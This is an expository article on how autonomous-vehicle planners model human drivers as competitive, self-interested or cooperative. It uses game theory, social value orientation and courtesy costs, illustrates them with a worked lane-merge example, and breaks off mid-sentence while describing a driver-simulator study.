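# Competitive and cooperative models of human drivers in autonomous vehicle planning

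## How an autonomous vehicle predicts drivers who respond to it

An autonomous vehicle's planner is the software that chooses its motion over the next few seconds. Which motions are safe depends partly on what the people sharing the road do, so the planner needs a model of other drivers to merge into a lane or turn across oncoming traffic. This model is a rule that predicts where nearby cars will shortly be from their present positions and speeds. Some planners model drivers as pursuing only their own progress, while others model them as also giving some weight to how things turn out for the people around them.

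### The planning loop

Planning runs as a loop. Sensors and mapping software locate the vehicle and its neighbours. A prediction module forecasts how the neighbours will move, and the planner picks a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. The controls follow the first part of that trajectory, then the loop restarts with new observations. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a planner of this type in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. It planned four seconds ahead and replanned ten times a second, so the car drove only the first tenth of a second of each plan.

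Frequent replanning corrects many prediction errors. If the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the next plan takes the braking into account. But replanning does not correct an error that recurs in every cycle, and predicting first and planning afterwards produces such an error. Suppose an autonomous car is waiting to merge into dense traffic. The forecast is that every car in the lane will hold its speed, which leaves no gap, so the planner waits. A tenth of a second later, the forecast and the plan are the same. A driver in the lane might well have slowed down if the autonomous car had started to move over, but the forecast ignored what the autonomous car would do. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement as a pipeline that passes other cars to the planner as unalterable moving obstacles. Roboticists call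 the resulting failure to move the frozen robot problem.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) point out in *INTERACT* that a more accurate forecast does not solve this problem. The forecast in the example may be perfectly accurate. The autonomous car waits, and the others drive on as predicted. But the planner lacks a forecast of what would have happened under a different plan.

How much it matters to predict other drivers' responses to the car depends on the situation. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition under which road users interact when the chance that they will want the same space at the same time appears to influence their behaviour. Most driving involves no such interaction. *INTERACT* tested one planner with two versions of a learned predictor, only one of which took the car's own intended manoeuvre as an input. On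 30 lane-change scenarios, leaving out that input lowered a 100-point driving score by 4.36 points because the car made slower progress, while collisions did not change. On a larger set of difficult but more varied scenarios, leaving it out did not lower the score.

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave the true future motion of the surrounding cars to several planners that already combined prediction with planning, and the planners drove no better. Part of the problem was which manoeuvres these planners considered. In one scenario that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners included a lane change among its candidates, so a forecast of how other drivers would respond to one would have been of little use.

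### Driver models without motives

In the simplest forecast, every car keeps its current speed and direction. This constant-velocity model is hard to improve on over a fraction of a second, but it is plainly wrong over several seconds of merging because it leaves out how drivers respond to what happens around them.

The intelligent driver model is the usual next step. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce motorway traffic jams. It covers a single lane and gives a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

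$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the bracket make the car speed up towards its desired speed $v_0$. The third makes it brake when the actual gap is shorter than the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a following time $T$ multiplied by the speed, and an allowance for how fast the car is closing in on the one ahead. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the car's maximum acceleration and its comfortable braking rate. Typical values in the original work are 120 km/h for $v_0$, 1.6 seconds for $T$, 0.73 m/s² for $a$ and 1.67 m/s² for $b$.

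When a car in the lane is travelling at 20 m/s with a clear road ahead, the formula gives it a gentle acceleration of about 0.6 m/s². A car about to merge from the ramp does not appear in the formula. Once that car is in the lane, 30 metres ahead and moving at 18 m/s, the desired gap becomes about 52 metres (with a standstill distance of 2 metres), and the formula gives braking of about 1.6 m/s². The driver in effect gives way, but only by responding to a car that is now in front, since the model contains no decision to yield. Its parameters can make a driver brisk or timid, but they involve no comparison of outcomes, so the modelled driver cannot be called selfish or considerate.

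*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) adds a hand-written yielding rule to a driver model. Each driver in the lane has a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1, and treats the merging car as the car in front if its time to reach the merge point is less than $c$ times the driver's own. At $c=1$ the driver makes room for any car that would get there first. At $c=0.5$ the merging car has to get there in less than half the driver's time, and at $c=0$ the driver ignores it until it has passed the merge point. This produces a useful range of behaviour, but $c$ describes only how readily a driver yields, not why.

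The intelligent driver model also matters because planners are often tested against it. It controls the surrounding cars in nuPlan's standard reactive mode, including in the lane-change tests described above. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that these cars react late in complex traffic because they respond only to the vehicle ahead. In their simulations, the planner's car collided with surrounding cars at a rate of 2.33% when those cars followed the intelligent driver model, and 1.45% when they followed a model learned from recorded driving. A good score in the standard test is therefore weak evidence of how a planner would perform among drivers who notice a merging car before it enters their lane.

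*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) classes the two models above as physics-based and distinguishes them from two other kinds. Neural networks, which now dominate the large prediction benchmarks, learn patterns of motion from data. Planning-based models treat each driver as pursuing an objective and predict whatever would serve it best. Because these models need a defined objective for each driver, they make assumptions about selfishness or cooperation explicit.

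### A merge as a game

A reward represents what a driver wants as a number that scores how good an outcome is for that driver. It usually combines progress, comfort and safety. A cost is a negative reward, and seconds lost are a convenient unit for costs in a merge.

In this example, an autonomous vehicle, car M, needs to enter a lane and can go or wait. Car L, driven by a human, is already in the lane and can yield or continue. Each cell below gives the seconds lost by M and then by L.

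| | L yields | L continues |
|---|---|---|
| **M goes** | 0, 1 | 100, 100 |
| **M waits** | 5, 2 | 4, 0 |

If M goes and L yields, M loses nothing and L loses one second by slowing down. If M waits and L continues, M loses four seconds until the next gap. If M waits and L yields, L slows down unnecessarily and M misses the gap, so both do worse than if L had continued. If M goes and L continues, they crash, and the penalty of 100 is large enough to outweigh any time saved. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) presents a two-car merge in a similar matrix. Real planners choose among many trajectories rather than two options per car, but this example already shows the difficulty.

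We assume for now that both drivers are self-interested, meaning each cares only about their own cost. A driver's best response is the choice with the lowest cost to them, given what the other does. If L yields, M's best response is to go, at a cost of 0 rather than 5. If L continues, M's best response is to wait, at a cost of 4 rather than 100. L's best response is to yield if M goes (1 rather than 100) and to continue if M waits (0 rather than 2).

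In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's plan is a best response to the other's, so neither can do better by changing only their own plan. The merge has two equilibria. In one, M goes and L yields. In the other, M waits and L continues. Both are consistent with two entirely selfish drivers, so a planner cannot predict whether L will yield from only the numbers in the table and the fact that L's driver is selfish.

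If each driver may choose at random, there is a third equilibrium, in which M goes about 2% of the time and L yields about 95% of the time. On average M loses 4.95 seconds and L loses 1.98, so each does worse than in either of the other two equilibria. In 93% of encounters M waits and L yields, so both cars hang back, and in about one in a thousand they crash.

Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, and "chicken" is the famous example. The two players need to do different things, and each would prefer that the other give way. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) regard settling on one equilibrium, meaning who goes first, as arguably the hard part of driving among others. A convention can settle it. In *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017), the players agree beforehand on "rules of the road" that pick one equilibrium when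 there are several. In the merge, a rule giving priority to the car already in the lane would mean that the merging car waits and the other continues. Such a rule works only to the extent that both drivers follow it, and in dense traffic people often let others in.

### Who commits first

Who commits first can also determine the outcome. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one party commits to a plan and the other then responds. If M leads, M goes, because L's best response is then to yield and M loses nothing, whereas if M waited, L would continue and M would lose four seconds. If L leads, L continues, because M then waits and L loses nothing, whereas if L yielded, M would go and L would lose a second. The possible losses are the same in both cases, and whoever commits first gets their preferred outcome.

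In the pipeline, a planner that fixes its forecast of L and then chooses its best response acts as the follower. If it forecasts that L will continue, it always waits. Letting the forecast depend on M's own plan can reverse the roles, so that L adapts instead. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the expected pattern, with more aggressive driving when forecasts are conditioned on the vehicle's own plan and more passive driving when they are not. *ALGAMES* (2019) illustrates the aggressive behavior with a simulation in which a slow car, modeled as the leader, cuts in front of a faster one.

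The weak point is the commitment, because L can respond to M's plan only if L's driver can see it or guess it correctly. The driver can see that M has begun to cross the lane marking, but can't see a trajectory in M's computer that is due to begin in two seconds. Fisac and colleagues object that treating the human as a pure follower requires her to know the vehicle's future path, which is realistic only over very short periods, and ignores her own attempts to influence the vehicle. If M and L each act as leader, M moves into the lane, L continues, and they crash.

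Two autonomous cars running the same software can have a similar problem. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in car parks. When two such cars meet in symmetrical positions, their identical rules lead them to make the same choice, so both yield or both try to go first. Fixing in advance which car yields does not help if both claim priority.

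### The best joint outcome

So far each driver has counted only their own lost seconds. The team optimum is the joint plan that loses the least total time, as if one controller drove both cars. Here that plan is for M to go and L to yield, which loses 1 second. If M waits, the total is 4 seconds when L continues and 7 when L yields. If M goes and L continues, they crash, which counts as 200 seconds.

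In this example the team optimum is also one of the two equilibria, so selfish drivers may reach it. They may equally settle on the other equilibrium, which has four times the total cost. Zanardi and colleagues measure this inefficiency with a standard ratio, the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The ratio is 4 here, counting only equilibria in which drivers don't choose at random.

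A planner that computes the team optimum and carries out M's half of it relies on L to carry out the other half. This is reasonable when the vehicles can communicate and have agreed to pursue a shared result, but risky when a stranger is driving L. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that planners which optimise everyone's motion together can become overconfident because they rely on other drivers in this way. L's driver would rather continue, and yielding would delay them by one second to save M four. Whether yielding seems worthwhile to L's driver depends on how much weight they give M's four seconds, which researchers often express as an angle called social value orientation.

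## What "competitive" and "cooperative" mean in a driver model

Researchers use "competitive" for three different assumptions about drivers, and "cooperative" for another three. These assumptions can lead a planner to opposite predictions. In the merge, a competitive driver brakes for a car that is already moving over under one assumption, but would rather crash than brake under another.

### Three meanings of "competitive"

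In the strict sense, a competitive driver wants to beat the other driver, as in a race, so the other's loss counts as a gain. *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner for two-car racing in which each car tries to get as far along the track as possible relative to the other. The planned trajectories included blocking and faking. Blocking may lose a car a little time, so it makes sense only if the car benefits from delaying the one behind.

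Many papers also call drivers "competitive" when they are merely self-interested. A self-interested driver gains nothing from anyone else's delay and would not give up any time to cause it. When M waits and L continues, M loses four seconds, but only as a side effect of L's saving time.

In a "non-cooperative game", each player chooses separately, and nothing outside the game forces anyone to keep an agreement. The term causes further confusion because it seems to describe selfish people, but the players can be selfish, generous or spiteful. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) models driving as a non-cooperative game whose players care about one another to varying degrees.

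### Three meanings of "cooperative"

"Cooperative" can mean that a driver gives some weight to the other's reward. Such a driver still makes their own choices and may put themselves first. This driver model is semi-cooperative.

"Cooperative" can also mean that all the vehicles optimise one combined objective, as in the team optimum. This is a much stronger assumption. It suits a platoon of lorries under common control, but Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles* that human drivers cannot join explicit teams and rarely share a single objective.

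Lin and Tian instead describe cooperative driving games as those in which vehicles communicate or coordinate, for example by radio, to improve a shared outcome. Communication and goodwill often go together, but neither requires the other. If M and L were both selfish and had radios, they could agree that M goes and L yields. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because that pair of plans is already a Nash equilibrium. A considerate driver without a radio can only hope that the other driver will understand why they are slowing down.

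Schwarting and colleagues also call an action cooperative if it improves the outcome for everyone. Selfish drivers often take such actions. For example, if M is already moving over, a selfish L brakes to avoid a crash, which benefits both drivers.

### How the labels slip

Two papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology show how easily these meanings get mixed up. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (Buckman, Karaman and Rus, 2023) simulates motorway traffic with different shares of considerate drivers. Its review of earlier work includes a category of "fully competitive" models, in which drivers have "competing goals of traveling as fast as possible". But wanting to travel fast is self-interested rather than competitive, since two drivers with that goal get in each other's way only when they need the same piece of road.

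The review places two planners in this category. The racing planner is competitive in the strict sense, and the planner by Fisac and colleagues handles ordinary overtaking and merging. The review also classifies the intelligent driver model as "non-cooperative", although that formula contains no motives.

The 2021 paper, which plans a route through traffic for an autonomous ambulance, compares its method with a baseline it calls a "fully cooperative zero-sum game". "Cooperative" is presumably a mistake for "competitive", because in a zero-sum game whatever one player gains the other loses, and the baseline's settings make its drivers competitive in the strict sense.

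Newer papers still use the terms differently. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a model of congestion at bottlenecks, calls drivers who place a negative value on other people's welfare "non-cooperative". *SocialTraj* (2025), which predicts the paths of nearby vehicles, reserves "competitive" for drivers who want to reduce others' rewards, and describes them as likely to block. It is safer to judge a model by the reward it gives its drivers than by the label it gives them.

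### Social value orientation

Social value orientation, or SVO, states the weight a driver gives to another's reward as an angle $\varphi$. Schwarting and colleagues define the driver's utility, the quantity the driver tries to make as large as possible, as

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the driver's own reward and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's. At 0 degrees the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the driver's own reward counts. At 45 degrees the two weights are equal, and at 90 degrees only the other's reward counts. At minus 45 degrees the weights are equal in size but opposite in sign, so the driver maximises the difference between the two rewards.

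Only the ratio of the weights, $\tan(\varphi)$, affects which option the driver prefers. When rewards are measured in time, this ratio is the largest number of seconds the driver would give up to save the other driver one second. That is one second for a driver at 45 degrees and a quarter of a second for a driver at 14 degrees.

Psychologists draw these angles on a ring, with the person's own reward on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical. People who place a negative value on their own reward fall beyond 90 degrees in either direction. The martyr, at 135 degrees, wants to lose so that the other gains, and the sadomasochist, at minus 135, wants both to lose. Driving models rarely include these types. Schwarting and colleagues leave them out, and *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* suggests that they might represent pathological driving.

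The angle comes from experiments like the one in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011), in which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf asked people to divide sums of money between themselves and a stranger. In one item, a participant could keep any amount from 50 to 100, and the stranger received 150 minus that amount. The stranger had no say, so participants did not have to guess what anyone else would do. The study recruited 56 people. Averaged over three sessions and three ways of measuring, about 59% were prosocial, 35% were individualists (psychologists' term for self-interested people) and 3% were competitive.

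These figures cast doubt on pure self-interest as a general assumption about people, but they do not apply directly to driving. In a separate group of 100 people, the angle had a correlation of only 0.24 with cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The test's questions also cover only part of the ring, so a perfectly consistent competitor scores about minus 16 degrees rather than minus 45, and a perfect altruist scores about 61 rather than 90. A planner that used these scores directly in the formula would treat people as less extreme than they are.

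### The angle in the merge

Suppose that M is self-interested and L commits first. Yielding then costs L one second, and continuing costs M four. These costs count as negative rewards, so L's utility is $-\cos(\varphi)$ for yielding and $-4\sin(\varphi)$ for continuing. L yields when

$$4\sin(\varphi) > \cos(\varphi), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \tan(\varphi) > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

which means an angle of more than about 14 degrees. L does not have to be a saint to let M in. It is enough for L to value M's time at a little over a quarter of their own.

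The quarter is the one second that L loses by yielding divided by the four seconds that M saves, so the threshold depends on the traffic. If the next gap were 20 seconds away, L would yield at any angle above about 3 degrees. In thin traffic, with another gap one second behind, L would yield only at angles above 45 degrees. So the same driver may let someone in during rush hour and drive past on a quiet evening, even though they care about other people just as much.

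The angle matters much less once M has committed, because even a selfish driver then yields to avoid a crash. The table shows what L does in both situations.

| L's angle | Type | Weight on own reward | Weight on M's reward | If L commits first | If M is already going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive (strict sense) | 0.71 | −0.71 | Continues | Continues, and they crash |
| 0° | Self-interested | 1 | 0 | Continues | Yields |
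| 45° | Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yields | Yields |
| 90° | Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Yields | Yields |

### Why strict competition does not fit ordinary traffic

The crash in the table's first row follows from the formula. At minus 45 degrees, L cares only about the difference between its own outcome and M's. Yielding to M leaves L one second behind. A crash gives both drivers the same penalty of 100, so the difference is zero and L prefers the crash. L would still prefer it if the penalty were 1,000 or a million, as long as it was the same for both drivers.

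If M is also at minus 45 degrees, each driver does better relative to the other by not yielding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a crash. A planner that took this model literally would have to expect a collision every time two such drivers met at a ramp, but real drivers, including rude ones, almost always brake.

Even racing planners assume that opponents care about avoiding a crash. The planner by Wang and colleagues estimates how far the other car will give way to avoid a collision, and uses this to get ahead. Another way to fix the model is to require every plan to avoid collisions, so that the driver competes only by choosing among such plans. L would then give way to a car already in the lane, but would still try to keep it from entering.

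A milder dislike of other drivers does not cause this problem. At any angle above about minus 44.7 degrees, L yields once M is going, just as a self-interested driver would. Spite would show up in other choices. Suppose L could close the gap by speeding up, which would make M wait four seconds longer but cause L discomfort equivalent to a half-second wait. A self-interested driver would not speed up, but a driver at minus 10 degrees would, because they would give up about 0.18 seconds of their own time for each second M loses. For a four-second delay, they would give up about 0.7 seconds, which is more than the half second required.

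### Goodwill does not decide who goes first

So far, one driver has committed first and the other has responded. Now suppose M and L choose at the same time and are both prosocial, meaning each wants to minimize the total cost.

Both drivers would like M to go and L to yield, which loses only 1 second in total. But suppose that M expects L to continue. The total loss would then be 200 if M goes and 4 if M waits, so M waits. If L expects M to wait, the total would be 7 if L yields and 4 if L continues, so L continues. Each has made the best choice given what they expect of the other, but they have settled on the worse of the two equilibria. The same two equilibria exist if both drivers are altruistic.

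Two prosocial drivers have no conflict of interest because they want the same equilibrium, whereas two selfish drivers want different ones. A flash of the headlights from L might therefore be enough for the prosocial pair to coordinate. Without a signal, they can do about as badly as selfish drivers. Like the selfish pair, they have a third equilibrium in which both choose at random. M waits and L yields in about 96% of encounters, and the average total loss is 6.91 seconds, compared with 6.93 for the selfish pair.

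An experiment with people also supports this. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 participants played a crossing game in pairs, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Players lost points for changing speed, earned a bonus for crossing first and received a heavy penalty for colliding. In the smoothest crossings across 3,456 rounds, the two players' SVO angles quickly came to total about 90 degrees, typically because one player claimed priority and the other gave way. The sum stayed below 90 degrees in collisions, and it rises above 90 when both players hold back.

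This supports the idea that players need complementary roles more than equal kindness. But Yang and colleagues recalculated the angles throughout each round from the state of the game, so the angles partly reflect who was giving way at that moment. The sum is also an incomplete guide, since two drivers can each have an angle of 45 degrees, for a sum of 90, and still both wait for the other to go.

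### A considerate driver may continue

Yielding can be the less considerate choice. Suppose L is a loaded lorry that would take a long time to regain its speed, so yielding to M delays L by six seconds instead of one. The total delay is now six seconds if L yields and still four if M waits, so the team optimum changes from L yielding to L continuing.

If L commits first, L now yields only when $\tan(\varphi)$ is greater than 6/4, or when the angle is above about 56 degrees. A prosocial driver at 45 degrees rightly continues, because stopping for M would waste two seconds overall. An altruistic driver would yield anyway and make the total worse. A planner would be wrong to infer that the lorry's driver was selfish from seeing the lorry drive on.

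### More than one neighbour

The formula has room for only one other driver, while L usually has several neighbours and may not feel the same about all of them. The 2021 paper by Buckman and colleagues therefore gives each driver a separate angle towards every other driver, called a pairwise angle. A driver can be at 45 degrees towards an ambulance and at 0 towards everyone else. The driver's utility is then

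$$U_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(\varphi_{ij})\, r_i + \sin(\varphi_{ij})\, r_j\right]$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is driver $i$'s angle towards driver $j$, and $N$ is the number of other vehicles.

This sum counts the driver's own reward once for every neighbour, but each neighbour's reward only once. A driver at 45 degrees towards everyone therefore weighs their own reward equally with the average of the others' rewards, and no longer maximises the total reward.

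If two cars are behind L and each loses one second when L yields, the total delay is 3 seconds if L yields and 4 if L continues, so yielding is best for the team. The formula instead adds L's own delay to the average delay of its three neighbours. That gives 1.67 seconds for yielding (1 + 2/3) and 1.33 for continuing (0 + 4/3), so L continues. The "prosocial" choice is always best for the team when there are two cars, but it may not be when there are four.

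### Objections to a single angle

An angle describes how a driver weighs two rewards against each other, but not how much the driver cares about either. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SocialDriveGen* that it therefore confuses reckless drivers with selfish ones. Neither gives much weight to other people, so a single angle can make them look alike. But a selfish driver cares a great deal about their own safety and brakes when M moves over, while a reckless driver cares little even about their own and may not brake.

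Their second complaint concerns what drivers can know. The standard formula has L weighing M's entire reward, including M's progress towards wherever M is going. L usually cannot see that destination. Tian and colleagues argue that L can realistically weigh only things such as M's safety and comfort, and they propose this reward instead:

$$R_i = \lambda\left[\cos(\varphi)\, R_i^{\text{intrinsic}} + \sin(\varphi)\, R_{-i}^{\text{intrinsic}}\right] + R_i^{\text{extrinsic}}$$

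The intrinsic rewards cover safety, comfort and ordinary good driving, for driver $i$ and for the other driver. The extrinsic reward is driver $i$'s own goal, such as completing a lane change. The number $\lambda$ sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with reaching that goal.

In the merge, we can count L's lost second as part of its goal and the crash as a matter of safety. If L is at 0 degrees and M is already going, L's penalty is 1 for yielding and $100\lambda$ for continuing. L yields if $\lambda$ is 1, but drives into M if $\lambda$ is below 0.01. In the second case L is reckless, though its angle is the same as a selfish driver's. A driver who is competitive in the strict sense would also crash, but for a different reason. A larger crash penalty would make the reckless driver brake, but it wouldn't affect the competitive driver if it applied equally to L and M.

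The point about recklessness seems right, but the point about hidden goals is stronger in some situations than in others. L has little idea whether the driver of a car cruising in the next lane needs to change lanes before the next exit, but when a car is at the end of a ramp with its indicator on, its goal is obvious, and L can make a fair guess at how long it will have to wait. A rule that stopped L from weighing M's delay at all would leave out a likely reason people let others merge. *SocialDriveGen* generates varied traffic for testing autonomous cars. Its experiments measure that traffic and do not establish which reward best describes human drivers.

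A single angle also leaves out fairness. Murphy and colleagues distinguish wanting the largest total from wanting equal shares, and they added questions to their test to separate the two. Someone who wants equal shares cares about the gap between the outcomes, whichever driver is ahead, and no fixed pair of weights can express that. Such a driver might let one car in and then refuse the next because they had already yielded once.

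### Courtesy as a cost

Instead of weighing everything that happens to the other driver, a planner can count only the trouble that its own car causes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, called this courtesy. They were worried that planners which anticipate people's responses had begun to exploit them, by cutting in or by edging forward at junctions to go first. In their method, M minimises

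$$C_M + \lambda_c \max\left(0,\; C_L - C_L^{\text{alt}}\right)$$

where $C_M$ and $C_L$ are the two drivers' costs under M's plan, $C_L^{\text{alt}}$ is what L would have lost in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much courtesy matters. M pays for making L worse off than in the alternative, but earns nothing for making L better off.

In the merge, L would lose no time if M stayed out of the way, but loses one second if M goes. M's cost of going is therefore $\lambda_c$, compared with 4 for waiting, so M goes unless it weights L's time more than four times as heavily as its own. Courtesy had gradual effects in the simulations by Sun and colleagues, which allowed a continuous range of manoeuvres. A selfish car merged with a small gap and made the human brake. As the weight on courtesy rose, the car left a larger gap, until the human could keep their speed.

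The hard part is choosing the alternative, which in effect means deciding who is entitled to the road. Sun and colleagues tried three: the autonomous car is not on the road, it does everything it can to help the human, or it carries on as it was. These often lead to the same behavior, as they do in the merge, but the results differed when a human wanted to turn right into the path of an autonomous car coming from the left. When the alternative was carrying on, the car went first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway. Under either of the other two, going first counted as discourteous, so the car slowed to let the human turn.

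The same idea can describe human drivers. Sun and colleagues used 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway to learn two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without. On another 53 lane changes, the version with courtesy produced paths that were closer to those the drivers had taken and left more room for the car behind. This is some evidence that people avoid inconveniencing one another. However, the drivers may have left more room because they were afraid of being hit from behind, and the version without courtesy may not have captured that fear because its only measure of safety was a simple one based on distance to nearby cars.

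## Planning among drivers assumed to be self-interested

A planner that assumes drivers are self-interested models L's driver with a reward function that has no term for M's progress. This assumption applies only to the human driver, and the autonomous vehicle's designers may still include other people's safety or comfort in the vehicle's reward.

### From rewards to a plan

The planner first needs a formula for what each driver wants. In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues wrote one for a car driver next to a convoy of trucks. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of penalties for departing from 30 m/s, using the controls hard, leaving the lane or the road, and getting close to a truck. The speed penalty is the squared difference from 30 m/s, so before weighting it is 4 at 28 m/s and 25 at 25 m/s.

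The weights often come from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward behind it. People drive in a simulator, and an algorithm looks for the weights that make their driving most probable. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the usual assumption about how reward and probability are related:

$$P(\mathbf{u}_L) \propto \exp\left(R_L(x^0, \mathbf{u}_M, \mathbf{u}_L)\right)$$

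Here $x^0$ is the cars' starting positions and speeds, $\mathbf{u}_M$ and $\mathbf{u}_L$ are the two drivers' steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, and $R_L$ is L's total reward over that time. Drivers usually choose high-reward trajectories, but the formula allows for mistakes.

The autonomous vehicle's reward depends on the other driver's controls, and the other driver's reward depends on the vehicle's, so the planner cannot optimise either plan alone. It looks for a pair of mutually consistent plans, such as a Nash equilibrium, or a leader's plan and the follower's response to it. The vehicle then carries out the first step of its plan, observes what the other driver did, and solves the problem again.

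These methods depend on knowing the other driver's reward. In *LUCIDGames*, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020) object that earlier game-theoretic planners required other drivers' objectives to be known in advance, which is rarely realistic. They propose estimating the objectives while driving.

### Iterative best response

Planners often find compatible plans for two cars, L and M, by optimising each in turn. The planner starts with a guess at L's plan, finds M's best response to it, then finds L's best response to M's new plan, and repeats until neither plan changes. Each plan is then a best response to the other, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. Some cooperative planners use the same loop but model several of the cars as driven by one controller.

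Suppose the planner's initial guess in the merge is that L will continue. M's best response is to wait, and L's best response to that is to continue, so the loop stops with M waiting for four seconds. If the initial guess is that L will yield, M's best response is to go, and L's best response to that is to yield, so the loop stops with M in the lane. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the initial guess alone determines who goes first.

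The order of the updates also matters, because the planner may never settle on a pair of plans if it revises both at once. Suppose it starts with M going and L continuing. M's best response is to wait, and L's is to yield. After both plans change, M's best response is to go and L's is to continue, so the planner returns to the starting plans and the cycle repeats.

The same difficulty is less visible in real planners, which search over continuous trajectories. They often start from the previous cycle's solution, which saves time and keeps the car from switching back and forth but also preserves a poor first guess. *SGTP* (2026), which presents a racing planner, lists convergence that depends on the starting point among the known faults of best-response solvers.

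### Iterative linear-quadratic games

Another approach solves for both drivers together by repeatedly simplifying the game. It starts from a guessed trajectory for each car and approximates the equations of motion as linear, and each driver's cost function as quadratic, near those trajectories. Games of this form have a known solution, which the planner computes by working backwards from the last time step. Simulating that solution gives new trajectories, and the planner repeats the process around them until the trajectories stop changing.

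In the feedback version, the solution for each driver is a rule rather than a fixed list of controls:

$$u_i = \bar{u}_i - K_i\,(x - \bar{x}) - k_i$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{u}_i$ are the current guesses for the cars' positions and speeds and for driver $i$'s controls. The matrix $K_i$ states how the driver corrects when the cars stray from the guess, and $k_i$ is an adjustment to the guess itself. M's plan can therefore allow for L adjusting its speed as M moves over. In the open-loop version, each driver chooses a full list of controls at the start, as in ordinary iterative best response.

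*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) examined both versions for racing. Racing suits the method because all the drivers want to finish ahead, whereas drivers in traffic have many different objectives, often unknown. The result still depends on the starting guess, because the simplified game is accurate only near the guessed trajectories. If the guess puts M behind L, the method will tend to refine that plan rather than find one with M in front.

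### The vehicle commits first

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues avoided searching for a Nash equilibrium by making the vehicle the leader. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh gives three reasons: the full game takes too much computation, people do not solve games in everyday tasks, and it is unclear which equilibrium to choose. Dragan, who worked on the planner, attributes the many equilibria to the two drivers having different rewards. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the merge has two equilibria even when both drivers want to minimise the same total.

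The planner solves one problem inside another:

$$\mathbf{u}_L^*(\mathbf{u}_M) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_L} R_L(x^0, \mathbf{u}_M, \mathbf{u}_L)$$

$$\mathbf{u}_M^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_M} R_M\left(x^0, \mathbf{u}_M, \mathbf{u}_L^*(\mathbf{u}_M)\right)$$

The first line gives L's best response to any plan M might adopt. The second gives the plan that is best for M, given L's response to it. In the merge, that plan is to go.

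L's driver cannot know M's plan, so Sadigh assumes that the driver extrapolates it from M's motion so far. The planner treats this extrapolation as equal to M's true plan, on the grounds that the two hardly differ over a short enough time. Stefansson and colleagues give this planner's horizon as half a second.

To improve a plan, the planner calculates how a small change in it would affect M's reward:

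$$\frac{dR_M}{d\mathbf{u}_M} = \frac{\partial R_M}{\partial \mathbf{u}_M} + \frac{\partial R_M}{\partial \mathbf{u}_L}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_L^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_M}$$

The first term is the direct effect, with L's plan held fixed. The second, the influence term, is the effect of L's response. For example, let $x$ be how far M pushes into the lane and $y$ how much L slows down. L dislikes slowing down and being crowded, so let its reward be $-y^2-(x-y)^2$. This is highest when $y=x/2$, so L slows by half a unit for each unit M pushes. Suppose that pushing one unit further lowers M's reward by 1 through added risk if L does nothing, and that each unit by which L slows raises M's reward by 3. Without the influence term, pushing further changes M's reward by −1, so M backs off. With it, the change is $-1 + 3 \times 0.5 = +0.5$, so M pushes on.

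Sadigh and colleagues tested whether real drivers respond as the model predicts. Ten licensed drivers used a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward covered its own speed and safety. In the experimental condition, it also included a bonus for getting the human to do something in particular:

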